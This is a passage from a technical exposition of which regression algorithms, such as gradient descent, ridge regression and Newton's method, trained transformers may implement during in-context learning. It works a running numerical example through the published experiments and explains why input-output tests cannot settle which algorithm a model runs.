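| 2 | (1, 0.5) | (2, 1) | 4.5 |
| 3 | (1, 0.25) | (2, 0.5) | 5.25 |

These answers are exactly what gradient descent would give with slopes of 1, 1.5 and 1.75, although no token has a separate entry for the slope.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer model that uses the same weights in both layers, and a five-layer model with separate weights for each layer. Both outperformed plain gradient descent with one step per layer. They behaved much like gradient descent early in training but later diverged from it.

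The researchers found that a modified algorithm, which they call GD++, fitted the trained models much better. Besides updating the outputs, each layer changes the inputs:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I-\gamma XX^\top)\,x_j.$$

In this formula, the columns of $X$ are the example inputs and $\gamma$ is a small number. The change shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most. Gradient descent is slow when the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others, and the change evens out the steepness. Suppose the eigenvalues of $XX^\top$, which measure the steepness, are 4 and 1. Each eigenvalue $\lambda$ becomes $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$, so with $\gamma=0.1$ they become 1.44 and 0.81. Their ratio falls from 4 to about 1.8, so the next step can make good progress in both directions.

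One objection is that the researchers fitted GD++ after the fact. Plain gradient descent didn't match the deeper models, so they turned to a variant with extra parameters. The five-layer model needed ten parameters, a step size and a $\gamma$ for each layer. Readers may also find it suspicious that single layers showed plain gradient descent if training can find something better.

A model's prediction comes from the query's output entry, so changing the inputs only helps if a later layer uses them. A one-layer model has no later layer, so changing the inputs doesn't improve its prediction.

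Independent evidence also supports GD++. Von Oswald and colleagues read $\gamma$ off the weights of trained two-layer models and found that it fell from 0.179 for prompts of ten examples to 0.029 for prompts of 100. They separately calculated which $\gamma$ would best even out the steepness of such data and got similar but slightly larger values. Ahn and colleagues started from the training loss and proved that, for equally spread inputs, GD++ corresponds to a critical point, where the loss is locally flat. A critical point need not be a minimum, but in their experiments a three-layer model had the predicted structure, and the loss at such points was close to zero.

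I find the objection more persuasive for the deepest models.

 

The simple correction that worked before was not enough for the five-layer model, and averaging the trained and constructed weights raised the loss. The evidence for this model is a close match in behaviour, which required fitting ten adjustable numbers. The theory is also weaker for several layers. Ahn and colleagues identified the global minimum for two layers only under restrictions on the weights. Under those restrictions, it is equivalent to two gradient steps with a separate step size for each input.

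### Softmax attention, separate tokens and curved functions

The match with gradient descent is only approximate in ordinary transformers, which use softmax attention. On the running example, a softmax head with the same queries, keys and values (and $\eta=1$) would put about 95% of its attention on the second example and output 3.9.

Von Oswald and colleagues found that a single softmax head performed worse than one gradient step, but that adding a second head closed much of the gap. When the match scores $s_i$ are small, $e^{s_i}$ is roughly $1+s_i$, so a softmax head gives every example an equal share of attention, plus a small adjustment for how well it matches. Subtracting a second head with opposite scores cancels the equal shares and leaves the adjustments, which are the weights linear attention would use. The cancellation works best when the inputs average to zero, as random training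 inputs roughly do.

The trained weights showed signs of this trick, since unwanted terms in the two heads had nearly opposite values and cancelled when added. Still, the two-headed layer did not easily reach the loss of gradient descent. Adding layer normalization, a standard rescaling of the residual stream, to linear attention also worsened both performance and the match with gradient descent.

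Putting each input and output in one token also departs from normal practice. When von Oswald and colleagues gave inputs and outputs separate tokens, a two-layer model matched the performance of one gradient step, not two, and took about ten times as long to train. Just before the model's performance jumped, the first layer's output at each token became highly sensitive to the neighbouring token. This suggests that the first layer joins each input to its output and the second takes the gradient step. This resembles an induction head, where the first layer also records a neighbouring token for the second to use. Softmax attention was useful in the first layer, because the researchers couldn't train the model with linear attention there.

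A linear fit is a serious limitation too, but MLPs can get around it. If an MLP first turns each input $x$ into a set of features $m(x)$, the attention layer can take a gradient step on a linear function of those features. Its answer becomes

$$\hat y=\eta\sum_i y_i\,\bigl(m(x_i)\cdot m(x_{\text{query}})\bigr).$$

The product in brackets is a kernel, a measure of how similar two inputs are. For example, the pairs (1, 1) and (2, 4) come from squaring. If $m(x)=x^2$ and the query is 3, the sum is $1\cdot(1\cdot 9)+4\cdot(4\cdot 9)=153$, and a step size of 1/17 gives the right answer, 9. Von Oswald and colleagues tested the idea on sine waves with ten examples per prompt. They compared a fully trained model with one whose attention layer they had fixed to the gradient-descent construction, and the two learned very similar functions. The features were in the weights, so the model did only the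 final linear fit in context.

None of this makes a regression model a good stand-in for a language model. The researchers trained their models directly on regression prompts, each containing a clear dataset and a clear question. A language model learns from ordinary text, and its examples often serve to show which question the user is asking. Predicting the next word also means choosing among categories, for which the standard linear method is logistic regression, and von Oswald and colleagues didn't analyze it. They expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. (How large language models handle examples is the subject of a later section.)

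### Larger transformers and other regression algorithms

Akyürek and colleagues studied standard transformers with softmax attention and MLPs. They proved that a transformer can take a gradient step on one example with a fixed number of layers and a residual stream width proportional to $d$, the number of input variables. With a width proportional to $d^2$, it can instead update an exact ridge regression solution.

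The second construction uses the Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates the inverse of a matrix when a new example arrives, so the model doesn't have to invert the matrix from scratch. In one dimension with a ridge penalty of 1, the stored inverse starts at 1. The example (1, 2) changes it to 1/2, and (2, 4) changes it to 1/6. Multiplying 1/6 by the sum of the products $x_iy_i$, which is 10, gives the ridge slope of 10/6 from before.

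Trained models probably don't follow these constructions literally. The constructed gradient step takes nine basic operations, and if each needs its own layer, a 16-layer model can't fit two steps. The experiments are better evidence of what trained models do, since the constructions only show what is possible.

In the main experiments, a 16-layer model trained on functions of eight inputs closely matched least squares on noise-free prompts. Nearest-neighbour methods, a single gradient step and one pass of gradient descent through the examples all matched the model much less closely. When the outputs contained noise, ridge regression with the Bayes-optimal penalty matched the model best, for all tested variances of the noise and the hidden weights.

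Smaller models behaved differently. With noise-free data:

- one-layer models came closest to a single gradient step, though the match was poor in absolute terms;
- models with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression;
- models with eight or more layers matched least squares.

The middle result is odd at first, because ridge regression has no advantage on noise-free data. One possible explanation is that these models run an iterative method and stop too early. In the table above, two gradient steps gave an answer of 4.5, and ridge regression with $\lambda=5/3$ gives 4.5 as well. (Why such matches can't identify the method is the subject of the next section.)

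The probing results mentioned in the first section come from a model that Akyürek and colleagues trained on functions of four inputs. The probes targeted the moment vector $X^\top y$, which is the number 10 in the running example, and the least-squares weight vector, which is the slope 2. They recovered the moment vector from about layer 7 and the weight vector from about layer 12. They did poorly on the input layer, so they weren't computing the answers from the raw examples. Probes for the moments also did much worse on a control model that was trained with one fixed weight vector and so had nothing to learn from the prompt.

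The order makes sense because computing the weights requires the moments. But it fits both of Akyürek and colleagues' constructions, so it doesn't show whether the model uses gradient descent or an exact solution.

A further candidate is Newton's method, which improves an estimate of the inverse $(X^\top X)^{-1}$ by repeated multiplication. According to Mahankali and colleagues, earlier theoretical work had shown that transformers can represent it. In one dimension, with $S$ as the sum of the squared inputs and $M$ as the estimate of $1/S$, the rule is

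$$M_{k+1}=M_k(2-SM_k).$$

In the running example, $S$ is 5 and the slope is $10M$. The comparison of answers below starts from $M_0=0.1$, which gives a slope of 1.

| Further steps | Gradient descent, $\eta=0.1$ | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 5.25 | 5.63 |
| 3 | 5.63 | 5.98 |
| 4 | 5.81 | 6.00 |

Each step of gradient descent halves the remaining error, while each step of Newton's method squares the error, measured as a fraction of the answer. So after $k$ steps, Newton's method is as accurate as gradient descent after $2^k$ steps in total.

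Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) used this difference in speed to distinguish the two in *Transformers Learn Higher-Order Optimization Methods for In-Context Learning*. They read out a prediction after each layer of a trained transformer and compared the sequence with the steps of each algorithm. The predictions improved at a rate similar to Newton's method, with each middle layer matching roughly three of its steps, whereas gradient descent would have needed exponentially more steps to match them. This is evidence against plain gradient descent in deeper softmax models, but it doesn't conflict with the theorems about a single linear-attention layer. GD++ is somewhere between the two algorithms, since it also uses $XX^\top$ to correct for uneven steepness, and von Oswald and colleagues compare it to a rough approximation of a matrix inverse.

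A transformer can also use different algorithms on different prompts. Bai, Chen and colleagues proved in *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) that a single transformer can implement several algorithms and use the examples in the prompt to select among them. Suppose the prompt contains a third pair, (3, 6). The model could fit the first two pairs with $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=1$, which predict 6 and 5 for the third, and keep $\lambda=0 $ because its error is smaller. On noisier prompts, the same weights might select $\lambda=1$. A test on one kind of prompt could therefore correctly identify the algorithm used there, but that result could be wrong for another kind.

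## Why can inputs and outputs not settle which algorithm is running?

Researchers have matched trained transformers with least squares, ridge regression, gradient descent and Newton's method, mostly by comparing predictions. The trouble with such matches comes out in a short argument:

1. Any test covers a finite number of prompts.
2. Different algorithms can give the same answers on all of those prompts.
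3. The same algorithms can give different answers on other prompts.
4. So a match on the tested prompts doesn't show which algorithm the model runs, or what it will answer elsewhere.

In the running example, where the prompt is (1, 2), (2, 4) and the query is 3, least squares and one gradient step with $\eta=0.2$ on the summed error both give 6. They give different answers if the prompt is (1, 2), (1, 2) and the query stays the same. Least squares still gives a slope of 2 and an answer of 6. The gradient step gives a slope of 0.2 times the sum of the products $x_iy_i$, which is now 4, so its slope is 0.8 and its answer is 2.4.

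More tests with the inputs 1 and 2 wouldn't have exposed the difference between the gradient step and least squares, whatever the outputs and queries, with or without noise. The gradient step's slope is $0.2\sum x_iy_i$ and the least-squares slope is $\sum x_iy_i/\sum x_i^2$, so the two are equal whenever the squared inputs add up to 5, as $1^2+2^2$ does.

The second premise is trivially true for any finite test, because a table of stored answers would also pass. Nobody thinks a transformer trained on fresh random functions uses such a table. But the gradient step is a realistic alternative, since training does produce it in a single linear-attention layer.

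Random sampling partly answers this argument. If a model agrees with least squares, to some tolerance, on 10,000 prompts drawn independently from one source, then with 95% confidence it disagrees on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 prompts from that source. This guarantee is useful, but it covers only the model's predictions on prompts from that source, not the algorithm that produces them.

### Different procedures, same answer

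Some different algorithms give the same outputs on every prompt. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, note that several distinct training procedures can often produce the same predictor. For linear regression, the proofs of equivalence take only a few lines.

Take gradient descent first. On half the summed squared error, it repeats the update

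$$w_{k+1}=w_k-\eta X^\top(Xw_k-y).$$

Each step adds a combination of the example inputs to the weights, so if the weights start at zero, they are always a combination of those inputs. With a small enough step size, the weights converge to a point where $X^\top(Xw-y)=0$, which is the condition for the smallest total squared error.

When there are fewer examples than inputs, many weight vectors meet this condition. Any other solution differs from the limit $w$ by a vector $v$ with $Xv=0$. Such a $v$ is at right angles to every example input, and hence to $w$, so

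$$\|w+v\|^2=\|w\|^2+\|v\|^2.$$

The limit is the shortest solution, which is the one that least squares picks by convention. For example, suppose the only example has the inputs (1, 2) and the output 5. The weights (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit it, with squared lengths of 25, 10 and 5. Gradient descent from zero can only move along (1, 2), and it stops at the shortest of the three. (The starting point matters here. From (2, −1) it would end at (3, 1).)

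Akyürek and colleagues found that their transformers reliably matched this shortest solution on prompts with too few examples. The match does not identify the algorithm, because several methods give the same answers. Gradient descent from zero reaches this solution, and so does a direct formula using the pseudo-inverse, which extends the matrix inverse to such cases. Bayesian inference also gives it in the limit of no noise, if the hidden weights are assumed to follow a bell curve around zero. Akyürek and colleagues suggest Bayesian inference as a possible explanation.

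The match between ridge regression and the Bayesian answer, stated without proof in the first section, is just as exact. Suppose each hidden weight has a normal prior with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, and the outputs have normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Up to a constant, the log of the posterior probability of $w$ is

$$-\frac{\|y-Xw\|^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\tau^2}.$$

Multiplying by $-2\sigma^2$ turns this into

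$$\|y-Xw\|^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\|w\|^2,$$

which is the quantity that ridge regression minimizes when $\lambda=\sigma^2/\tau^2$. So the ridge solution is the most probable weight vector. The posterior is itself a normal distribution, whose peak is also its mean, so the ridge solution is the posterior mean as well.

A model that answers 5 on the running example, as ridge regression does with $\lambda=1$, could be using any of several algorithms. It could invert $X^\top X+\lambda I$. It could draw many weight vectors from the posterior and average their predictions, which is how Hill and colleagues compute their Bayesian baseline. It could also fit plain least squares to noisy copies of the inputs. Independent noise of variance $s^2$ on each input adds $ns^2\|w\|^2$ to the expected squared error, where $n$ is the number of examples, so noise of variance 1/2 on two examples has the same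 effect as $\lambda=1$.

Other matches hold only on some prompts. In one dimension, write $S$ for the sum of the squared inputs. After $k$ steps from zero, gradient descent reaches the fraction $1-(1-\eta S)^k$ of the least-squares slope, and ridge regression reaches the fraction $S/(S+\lambda)$. With $S=5$, two steps at $\eta=0.1$ reach three quarters of the slope, and so does ridge regression with $\lambda=5/3$, so both give 4.5 on the running example. But on (1, 2), (1, 2), where $S=2$, the gradient steps give 2.16 and ridge regression gives about 3.27.

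The small models that came closest to ridge regression on noise-free data may therefore have been stopping an iterative method early. With several inputs, $S$ becomes a matrix with a different eigenvalue in each direction, and no single $\lambda$ reproduces the gradient steps in every direction. A finer comparison could distinguish the two methods, but only if it includes both. Ranking known algorithms by how well they fit can't show that the right one is among them.

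### Same end point, different route

Gradient descent and Newton's method also end in the same place. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, the retitled version of their paper on higher-order methods, write the Newton rule from the previous section, now for several inputs, as

$$M_{k+1}=2M_k-M_kSM_k,\qquad w_k=M_kX^\top y,$$

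with $S=X^\top X$ and a starting matrix $M_0$ proportional to $S$.

In a direction where $S$ has eigenvalue $s>0$, let $e_k$ be the fraction of the least-squares weight still missing after $k$ steps. Gradient descent gives $e_{k+1}=(1-\eta s)\,e_k$, and Newton's method gives $e_{k+1}=e_k^2$. With suitable starting values and step sizes, $e_k$ shrinks to zero under both methods. In a direction with $s=0$, the examples contain no information, and both methods leave the weight at zero. Both therefore converge to the shortest least-squares solution, so we can't tell from a model's final prediction which method it used.

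This is why Fu and colleagues read out a prediction after every layer, which requires access to the activations. Even then, they could identify only how fast the predictions improved across layers, not which algorithm produced them. The predictions also improved at a rate similar to that of BFGS, another algorithm that estimates the curvature of the loss. After the first version of the paper appeared, other researchers found a variant of gradient descent that mimics Newton's method by approximating the inverse implicitly. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that transformers approximate some second-order method.

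Comparing average losses is even weaker evidence, because two models can have the same loss and still give different answers. If the right answer is 6, for example, answers of 5 and 7 have the same squared error. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) makes this kind of comparison on logistic regression, plotting the loss of trained transformers with 1 to 40 layers against steps of Newton's method.

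Fu and colleagues found that two methods with about the same average error can differ greatly on particular queries. They trained an LSTM on linear regression, and its error was about the same as that of Newton's method stopped after five steps. They then tested both methods on examples from earlier in the same prompt. The LSTM did better on recent examples than on old ones, as an algorithm that updates on one example at a time would. Five steps of Newton's method did equally well on recent and old examples.

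### Directions that the training inputs never use

The choice of queries can't always help. Under some conditions, even unlimited testing on the training distribution leaves part of a model's behaviour undetermined.

A trained linear-attention layer of the kind that Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, analyze makes predictions of the form

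$$\hat y=x_{\text{query}}^\top P\sum_i x_iy_i,$$

where $P$ is a matrix fixed by the weights. (They also divide by the number of examples, which $P$ can absorb when that number is constant.) Now suppose that every input in training, including the queries, lies in a subspace $A$ of the input space, and let $B$ be the part at right angles to $A$. If $\Pi_A$ is the matrix that projects onto $A$, then $\Pi_Ax=x$ for every training input, and the prediction equals

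$$\hat y=x_{\text{query}}^\top\,(\Pi_AP\,\Pi_A)\sum_i x_iy_i.$$

So the training loss depends on $P$ only through $\Pi_AP\,\Pi_A$, its action within $A$. The parts of $P$ that map to or from directions in $B$ do not affect the loss. Two layers that agree within $A$ therefore have the same loss on every training prompt, and no test inside $A$ can distinguish them.

In a small case with two inputs, suppose the second is zero throughout training. Let $P$ be the diagonal matrix with entries 0.2 and $s$. The table gives the layer's outputs when the running example is placed on the first input and when it is placed on the second.

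| Value of $s$ | Inputs (1, 0), (2, 0), query (3, 0) | Inputs (0, 1), (0, 2), query (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 6 |
| −5 | 6 | −150 |

The loss does not change with $s$, so training $P$ directly would leave $s$ where it started, or shrink it towards zero if training penalised large weights. Only a model with $s=0.2$ treats both inputs alike, and nothing in the data favours that value.

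This result depends on the restriction being on the inputs. Kwon and colleagues instead let the inputs fill the whole space and kept the hidden weights almost entirely within a subspace. The training inputs then reach every direction, so the loss determines all of $P$, and the best layer suppresses directions outside that subspace.

The derivation is also specific to linear attention. A transformer with softmax attention and MLPs has no single matrix $P$, so we can't use the algebra to predict what it will do with inputs in $B$. Finding out requires experiments on shifted inputs, which Hill and colleagues, among others, have run.

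### The learned state leaves no record

Another reason is where the learning happens. If Akyürek and colleagues are right that the activations encode a smaller model, that model is specific to a single run and need not persist after the run ends.

The output need not contain this learned state either. To do least squares with 20 input variables from running sums, a model needs the 210 distinct entries of $X^\top X$ and the 20 entries of $X^\top y$, but it outputs only one number. In the running example, the answer 6 could come from a stored slope of 2, from the sums 10 and 5, or from a chain of leftover errors in which no token holds a slope. Running time also doesn't reveal the algorithm, because a standard transformer performs the same operations on any two prompts of equal length.

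An observer can recover more by varying only the query and fitting a weight vector to the predictions, as in several of the experiments above. In the running example, queries of 3, 4 and 5 with answers of 6, 8 and 10 would give a fitted slope of 2. But the observer computes this slope from the outputs, and would get the same slope from a model that gives those answers without ever representing it. The fitted weights compactly describe the model's function on that prompt, but they give little information about the intermediate steps.

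### What behaviour can rule out

A hypothesis is easier to refute than to confirm, since one clear mismatch can be enough. A model that is given the examples (1, 2), (1, 2) and answers 2.4 for the query 3 is not doing least squares. Hill and colleagues report a subtler mismatch in ordinary transformers, on prompts from the training distribution. Once a prompt had more examples than inputs, least squares had an error several orders of magnitude lower than the transformers did. This rules out exact least squares, although the transformers could still be approximating it.

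Outputs can rule out more when combined with a fact about the architecture. Fu and colleagues gave a 12-layer transformer inputs whose variance was 100 times as large in half of the directions as in the other half. Its accuracy was close to that of 21 steps of Newton's method. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge on the same data, so the model can't have been taking one plain gradient step per layer. Adding a fixed preconditioner wouldn't have made that explanation work, because the directions changed at random from prompt to prompt.

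The most developed test of this kind is aimed at the Bayesian account of in-context learning. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, start from data whose order carries no information, such as repeated tosses of one coin. For such data, a Bayesian's predictions must have the martingale property from the first section, which in symbols is

$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid Z_{1:n})=p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid Z_{1:n})\quad\text{for every }k\ge 1.$$

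The forecast for the next observation equals the forecast for any later one, because the Bayesian treats all observations as draws from the same unknown source $\theta$. Both forecasts are therefore the average of $p(z\mid\theta)$ over the posterior.

For example, a Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior and sees two heads and one tail gives the next toss a 3/5 chance of heads. If that toss is heads, the forecast rises to 4/6, and if it is tails, it falls to 3/6. The average is $\tfrac35\cdot\tfrac46+\tfrac25\cdot\tfrac36=\tfrac35$, so the Bayesian expects no drift. By contrast, suppose a predictor gives heads an 80% chance after a head and a 40% chance after a tail. Just after a head, its forecast is 80% for the next toss but $0.8\cdot0.8+0.2\cdot0.4$, or 72%, for the toss after that, so its forecast drifts without new data.

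Falck and colleagues tested language models by having each one continue a sequence many times, sampling from its own predictions. They checked whether the average of the samples drifted, and whether changes between later samples were correlated with earlier ones. To estimate how much variation to expect by chance, they ran a Bayesian reference model through the same procedure. The language models were Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4.

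After 50 observed coin tosses, most models stayed within the expected range over the next 25 samples, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Deviations were more frequent over 100 samples. On numbers drawn from a normal distribution, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated in the main setting, and GPT-3.5 deviated from the Bayesian reference in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a made-up medical dataset written in words, in which a symptom raised the probability of a disease from 30% to 70%.

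A Bayesian's uncertainty should also shrink at a known rate as data accumulate. Falck and colleagues found that uncertainty shrank more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and that GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen little data. They conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. As a practical example, they describe a drug company that uses a language model halfway through a trial to fill in the missing patients and help decide whether to stop early. Without the martingale property, the predicted outcome for a patient can depend on whether the model fills in that patient first or last.

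The test can refute the hypothesis but can't confirm it, because the martingale property is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian prediction. Passing also wouldn't show which algorithm the model is running. For example, a model that counts heads and tails and adds one to each count passes perfectly without representing a prior or a posterior.

It is less clear how much the failures refute. A model that is Bayesian except for a 1% chance of a slip at each step would slip at least once in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step ones. Falck and colleagues therefore emphasize short continuations and remove outliers. The test also assumes that the model treats the order of the data as irrelevant. A Bayesian model that allowed for order to matter, as it does in nearly all text, could fail too. Xie and colleagues' Bayesian account uses hidden Markov models, in which order matters.

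Later work suggests that many of the violations are small or temporary:

- *Position* (2025) applied the test to prior-fitted networks, which are transformers trained to do Bayesian prediction on data generated from a chosen prior. Even these violated the property slightly in the first few steps and then settled.
- *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B on common-sense questions, with clear drift among the early samples and stable averages after that.
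- *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that exact Bayesian prediction is untenable for present language models, partly because reordering the examples can change their predictions. It asks instead how many extra bits the violations cost over a whole sequence, and argues that the total can stay close to the Bayesian optimum.

The evidence strongly suggests that language models do not perform exact Bayesian updating on data of this kind, but it does little to rule out that they approximate it. Small violations in particular are weak evidence, because even prior-fitted networks, which were trained for Bayesian prediction, show early drift.

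### A sample of behaviour and all of it

Suppose someone had a model's answer to every possible prompt, and every answer matched least squares. They would know what the model predicts on any input, including strange ones, but not which algorithm it uses, because several algorithms compute least squares on every prompt.

No one can have such a list for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ prompts of just ten tokens. Any real sample of behaviour leaves open both which algorithm is running and how the model would answer untested prompts, and these two questions are easy to confuse. The equivalence between ridge regression and the posterior mean leaves only the first question open, because the two always give the same answer. The gradient step that matches least squares on the inputs 1 and 2 leaves both open, because the two methods can differ on other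 inputs.

Predicting a model's answers to untested prompts from a sample of its answers requires an assumption about the kind of procedure that produced them. Knowledge of the architecture can sometimes supply that assumption. If a researcher knows that a model with 20-dimensional inputs computes $x_{\text{query}}^\top P\sum_i x_iy_i$, then only the 400 entries of $P$ are unknown, and 400 prompts are enough to find them. Each prompt contains one example and a query. The example's input and the query each have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the example's output is 1, so the model's answer is one entry of $P$. Once all the entries are known, the researcher can predict the model's answer to any prompt, inside the training subspace or outside it. But the formula came from knowing the architecture, and no comparably short formula is available for a 12-layer transformer with softmax attention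 and MLPs.

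## What do tests outside the training distribution show?

A transformer that has learned least squares as a general method should also give the right answers on inputs unlike its training data. Hill and colleagues checked this by training transformers on half of the input space and testing them on the other half.

The transformers had 12 layers and the GPT-2 architecture. Each prompt contained 40 noise-free examples of a linear function with a 20-dimensional input. In the main experiment, every training input came from a randomly chosen 10-dimensional subspace, A. The researchers then tested the model on linear functions with new hidden weights, using inputs from A, from the 10-dimensional subspace B at right angles to A, and from the whole space.

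The error of least squares drops to almost zero after 10 examples in A or B, and after 20 in the whole space. The transformer also did well in A, apart from the excess error noted in the previous section. In B its error was much higher, although the problems there are no harder. When the researchers blended the A and B parts of the inputs, the transformer's error rose gradually with the share from B.

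This result rules out least squares, and also ridge regression, Newton's method, and gradient descent from zero with a single step size. All of these methods give the same answer if you rotate every input in a prompt, including the query. Some rotation carries A onto B, so they would do equally well in both.

### A procedure tuned to the training data

The failure in B is consistent with a procedure that suits only the training data, and a second experiment makes such a procedure quite plausible. In that experiment, the inputs filled the whole space, but the hidden weights in training all came from A. The model again did well on new hidden weights from A and much worse on hidden weights from B.

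Hill and colleagues also tried weight subspaces with 5 and 15 dimensions, and the error levelled off after about 5 and 15 examples respectively. Least squares needs 20 examples because the inputs still have 20 dimensions. So the model was using the fact that the weights always lay in the same subspace.

A simple procedure that does this projects each input onto A and then runs least squares. If the weights $w$ lie in A, then $w\cdot x$ equals $w\cdot\Pi_Ax$, so the projection loses nothing and ten examples are enough. If the weights lie in B, the outputs have no relation to the projected inputs, and the procedure fits noise. With $n$ examples and a subspace of $q$ dimensions, its expected error is

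$$1+\frac{q}{n-q-1},$$

on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. For $n=40$ and $q=10$ this is about 1.34. An algorithm that is exactly right on the training distribution would therefore do worse on this test than a model that ignored the prompt.

Hill and colleagues compared their first model, the one trained on restricted inputs, with projected least squares. The two had different errors on the blended inputs, so the model doesn't simply run least squares within A. But many other tuned procedures remain possible, because training on inputs from A doesn't determine how a model treats B, as the previous section showed for linear attention.

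### A warning sign in the residual stream

The same researchers looked for signs of failure inside the model. For each prompt, they collected the residual-stream vectors at the input positions, just before the final readout, and found the directions that accounted for most of the vectors' size. On prompts from A, two directions dominated, and they were almost the same two across prompts. On prompts from B, the vectors spread over more directions, which varied from prompt to prompt.

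This pattern, which they call a spectral signature, detects unfamiliar prompts fairly well. They measured how closely each prompt's two main directions matched the usual ones, and defined a region meant to contain 95% of prompts from A. The region contained 94% of further prompts from A, but only 19% of prompts from B. For a model trained on the whole space, the figures were 91% for A and 93% for B, so the signature depends on what the model was trained on and not on anything peculiar to B.

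Prompts that matched the signature more closely also had lower loss, but this correlation pools prompts from A and B, so it may largely reflect which subspace each prompt came from. The signature also appears at the last step, when the model needs to encode little more than one number. The signature is therefore more useful as a warning than as evidence about the algorithm.

### Larger numbers

Models can also fail when the numbers get larger. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, trained more than 30 transformers on functions of one variable, $f(x)=ax+b$. When $a$, $b$ and $x$ were all between −5 and 5, the largest possible output in training was $5\times5+5=30$. The models fitted new functions reasonably well when the outputs were within ±30. Just beyond that, their answers flattened out near 30 or −30, then became erratic further out. Training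 on a wider range raised the limit but made the models less accurate on small numbers.

Naim and colleagues conclude that the models don't use linear regression. They also reject plain memorization, because the models worked on functions that weren't in training. They suggest instead that the models adapt stored input-output mappings from similar training sequences, but say they haven't shown this.

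A simpler cause partly explains the ceiling. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025) points out that a standard transformer normalizes its final vector before the readout. This limits the vector's length, and therefore the size of any prediction read from it. Such a model can't compute even $f(x)=x$ for every $x$, however good its earlier layers are.

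They trained 12-layer transformers on polynomials with coefficients and inputs between −1 and 1, and then tested them with larger coefficients. For linear functions, the average squared errors were as follows. (The last two rows follow from the test distributions by integration.)

| Coefficients up to | ±1 (as in training) | ±2 | ±3 | ±5 | ±7 | ±10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 10.36 | 27.06 |
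| Always answering zero | 0.44 | 1.78 | 4.00 | 11.1 | 21.8 | 44.4 |
| Least squares, with answers capped at ±2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 3.47 | 9.84 | 25.96 |

The largest possible output in training was 2. Capping the predictions of exact least squares at that value gives errors close to the transformer's, so a good regression algorithm with capped output would show much of the same collapse.

Two further experiments by Naim and colleagues count against this account, though. In the first, they rescaled the outputs in each prompt to a standard size and scaled the prediction back afterwards. If the model were running least squares with a capped output, this should have removed the failure, but the failure remained. In the second, they trained a model without the final normalization. Its predictions had no ceiling and were accurate in the training range, but its error still rose sharply with larger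 coefficients. They also found a second problem in the attention layers, which can concentrate on a small part of the prompt when the numbers are unlike those in training.

### Which algorithms do these failures refute?

Larger coefficients are a demanding test of whether the transformer uses a standard algorithm. Least squares, ridge regression, Newton's method and gradient descent from zero all predict a weighted sum of the example outputs, with weights that depend only on the inputs. If every output is ten times as large, the prediction is too, and the error remains the same fraction of the right answer. But the transformer's error grew from 0.002% to 61% of the error from always answering zero. None of these methods can describe the model over the whole range without some extra limit, such as a cap.

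Larger inputs are a weaker test, because gradient descent with a fixed step size can fail it. When Hill and colleagues multiplied the inputs by up to 10, the transformer's error rose rapidly while that of least squares stayed flat. By the one-dimensional formula from the previous section, $k$ steps of gradient descent leave the fraction $(1-\eta S)^k$ of the slope missing. In the running example, where the squared inputs add up to $S=5$, 12 steps with $\eta=0.1$ leave only 0.02% missing. Doubling the inputs raises $S$ to 20, and the estimated slope is back at zero after 12 steps. Tripling them makes the error about 3.4 million times the slope.

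So an abrupt collapse is compatible with a real algorithm whose step size suits only the training inputs. When Hill and colleagues trained another model on inputs at three different scales, its errors on unfamiliar scales were substantially smaller.

### Limited precision

Another objection to the least-squares account applies even to prompts like those in training. In *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?* (2024), Liu, Grogan and colleagues found that the squared error of transformers levels off at around $10^{-5}$, even when the examples fully determine the answer. Gradient descent reaches an error nine orders of magnitude smaller.

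Their later paper, *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025), reports better results on problems with 20 examples and 5 unknown weights. The deepest transformers reached an error of about $10^{-8}$, almost a million times worse than gradient descent. Going from 32 to 64 layers hardly helped. In a 12-layer model, making the hidden weights ten times as large raised the error by a factor of $10^8$.

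Liu and colleagues trace part of the problem to multiplication, which both gradient descent and Newton's method need. They prove that one layer of softmax attention with a single head can't square numbers exactly, and an 8-layer transformer trained only to multiply still had an error of about $10^{-6}$. If a transformer ran a regression algorithm with imprecise multiplications, its error would also level off.

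They also trained models without softmax to take single gradient steps. Applying these models repeatedly reduced the error to about $10^{-13}$, and one of them lost 10,000 times less accuracy on unfamiliar targets than a standard transformer did. Networks can therefore learn a regression procedure that carries over to new problems, though here the researchers chose the procedure and trained the models on it directly.

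### When transformers do generalize

Ordinary training on prompts can also produce a general solution if the tasks are varied enough. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) used linear functions of 10 inputs, each function having a weight vector of length 1, so every task was a point on a sphere. They drew the training tasks from a cap around one fixed direction and varied the angle between the centre of the cap and its edge from 15° to 180°, where the cap covers the whole sphere.

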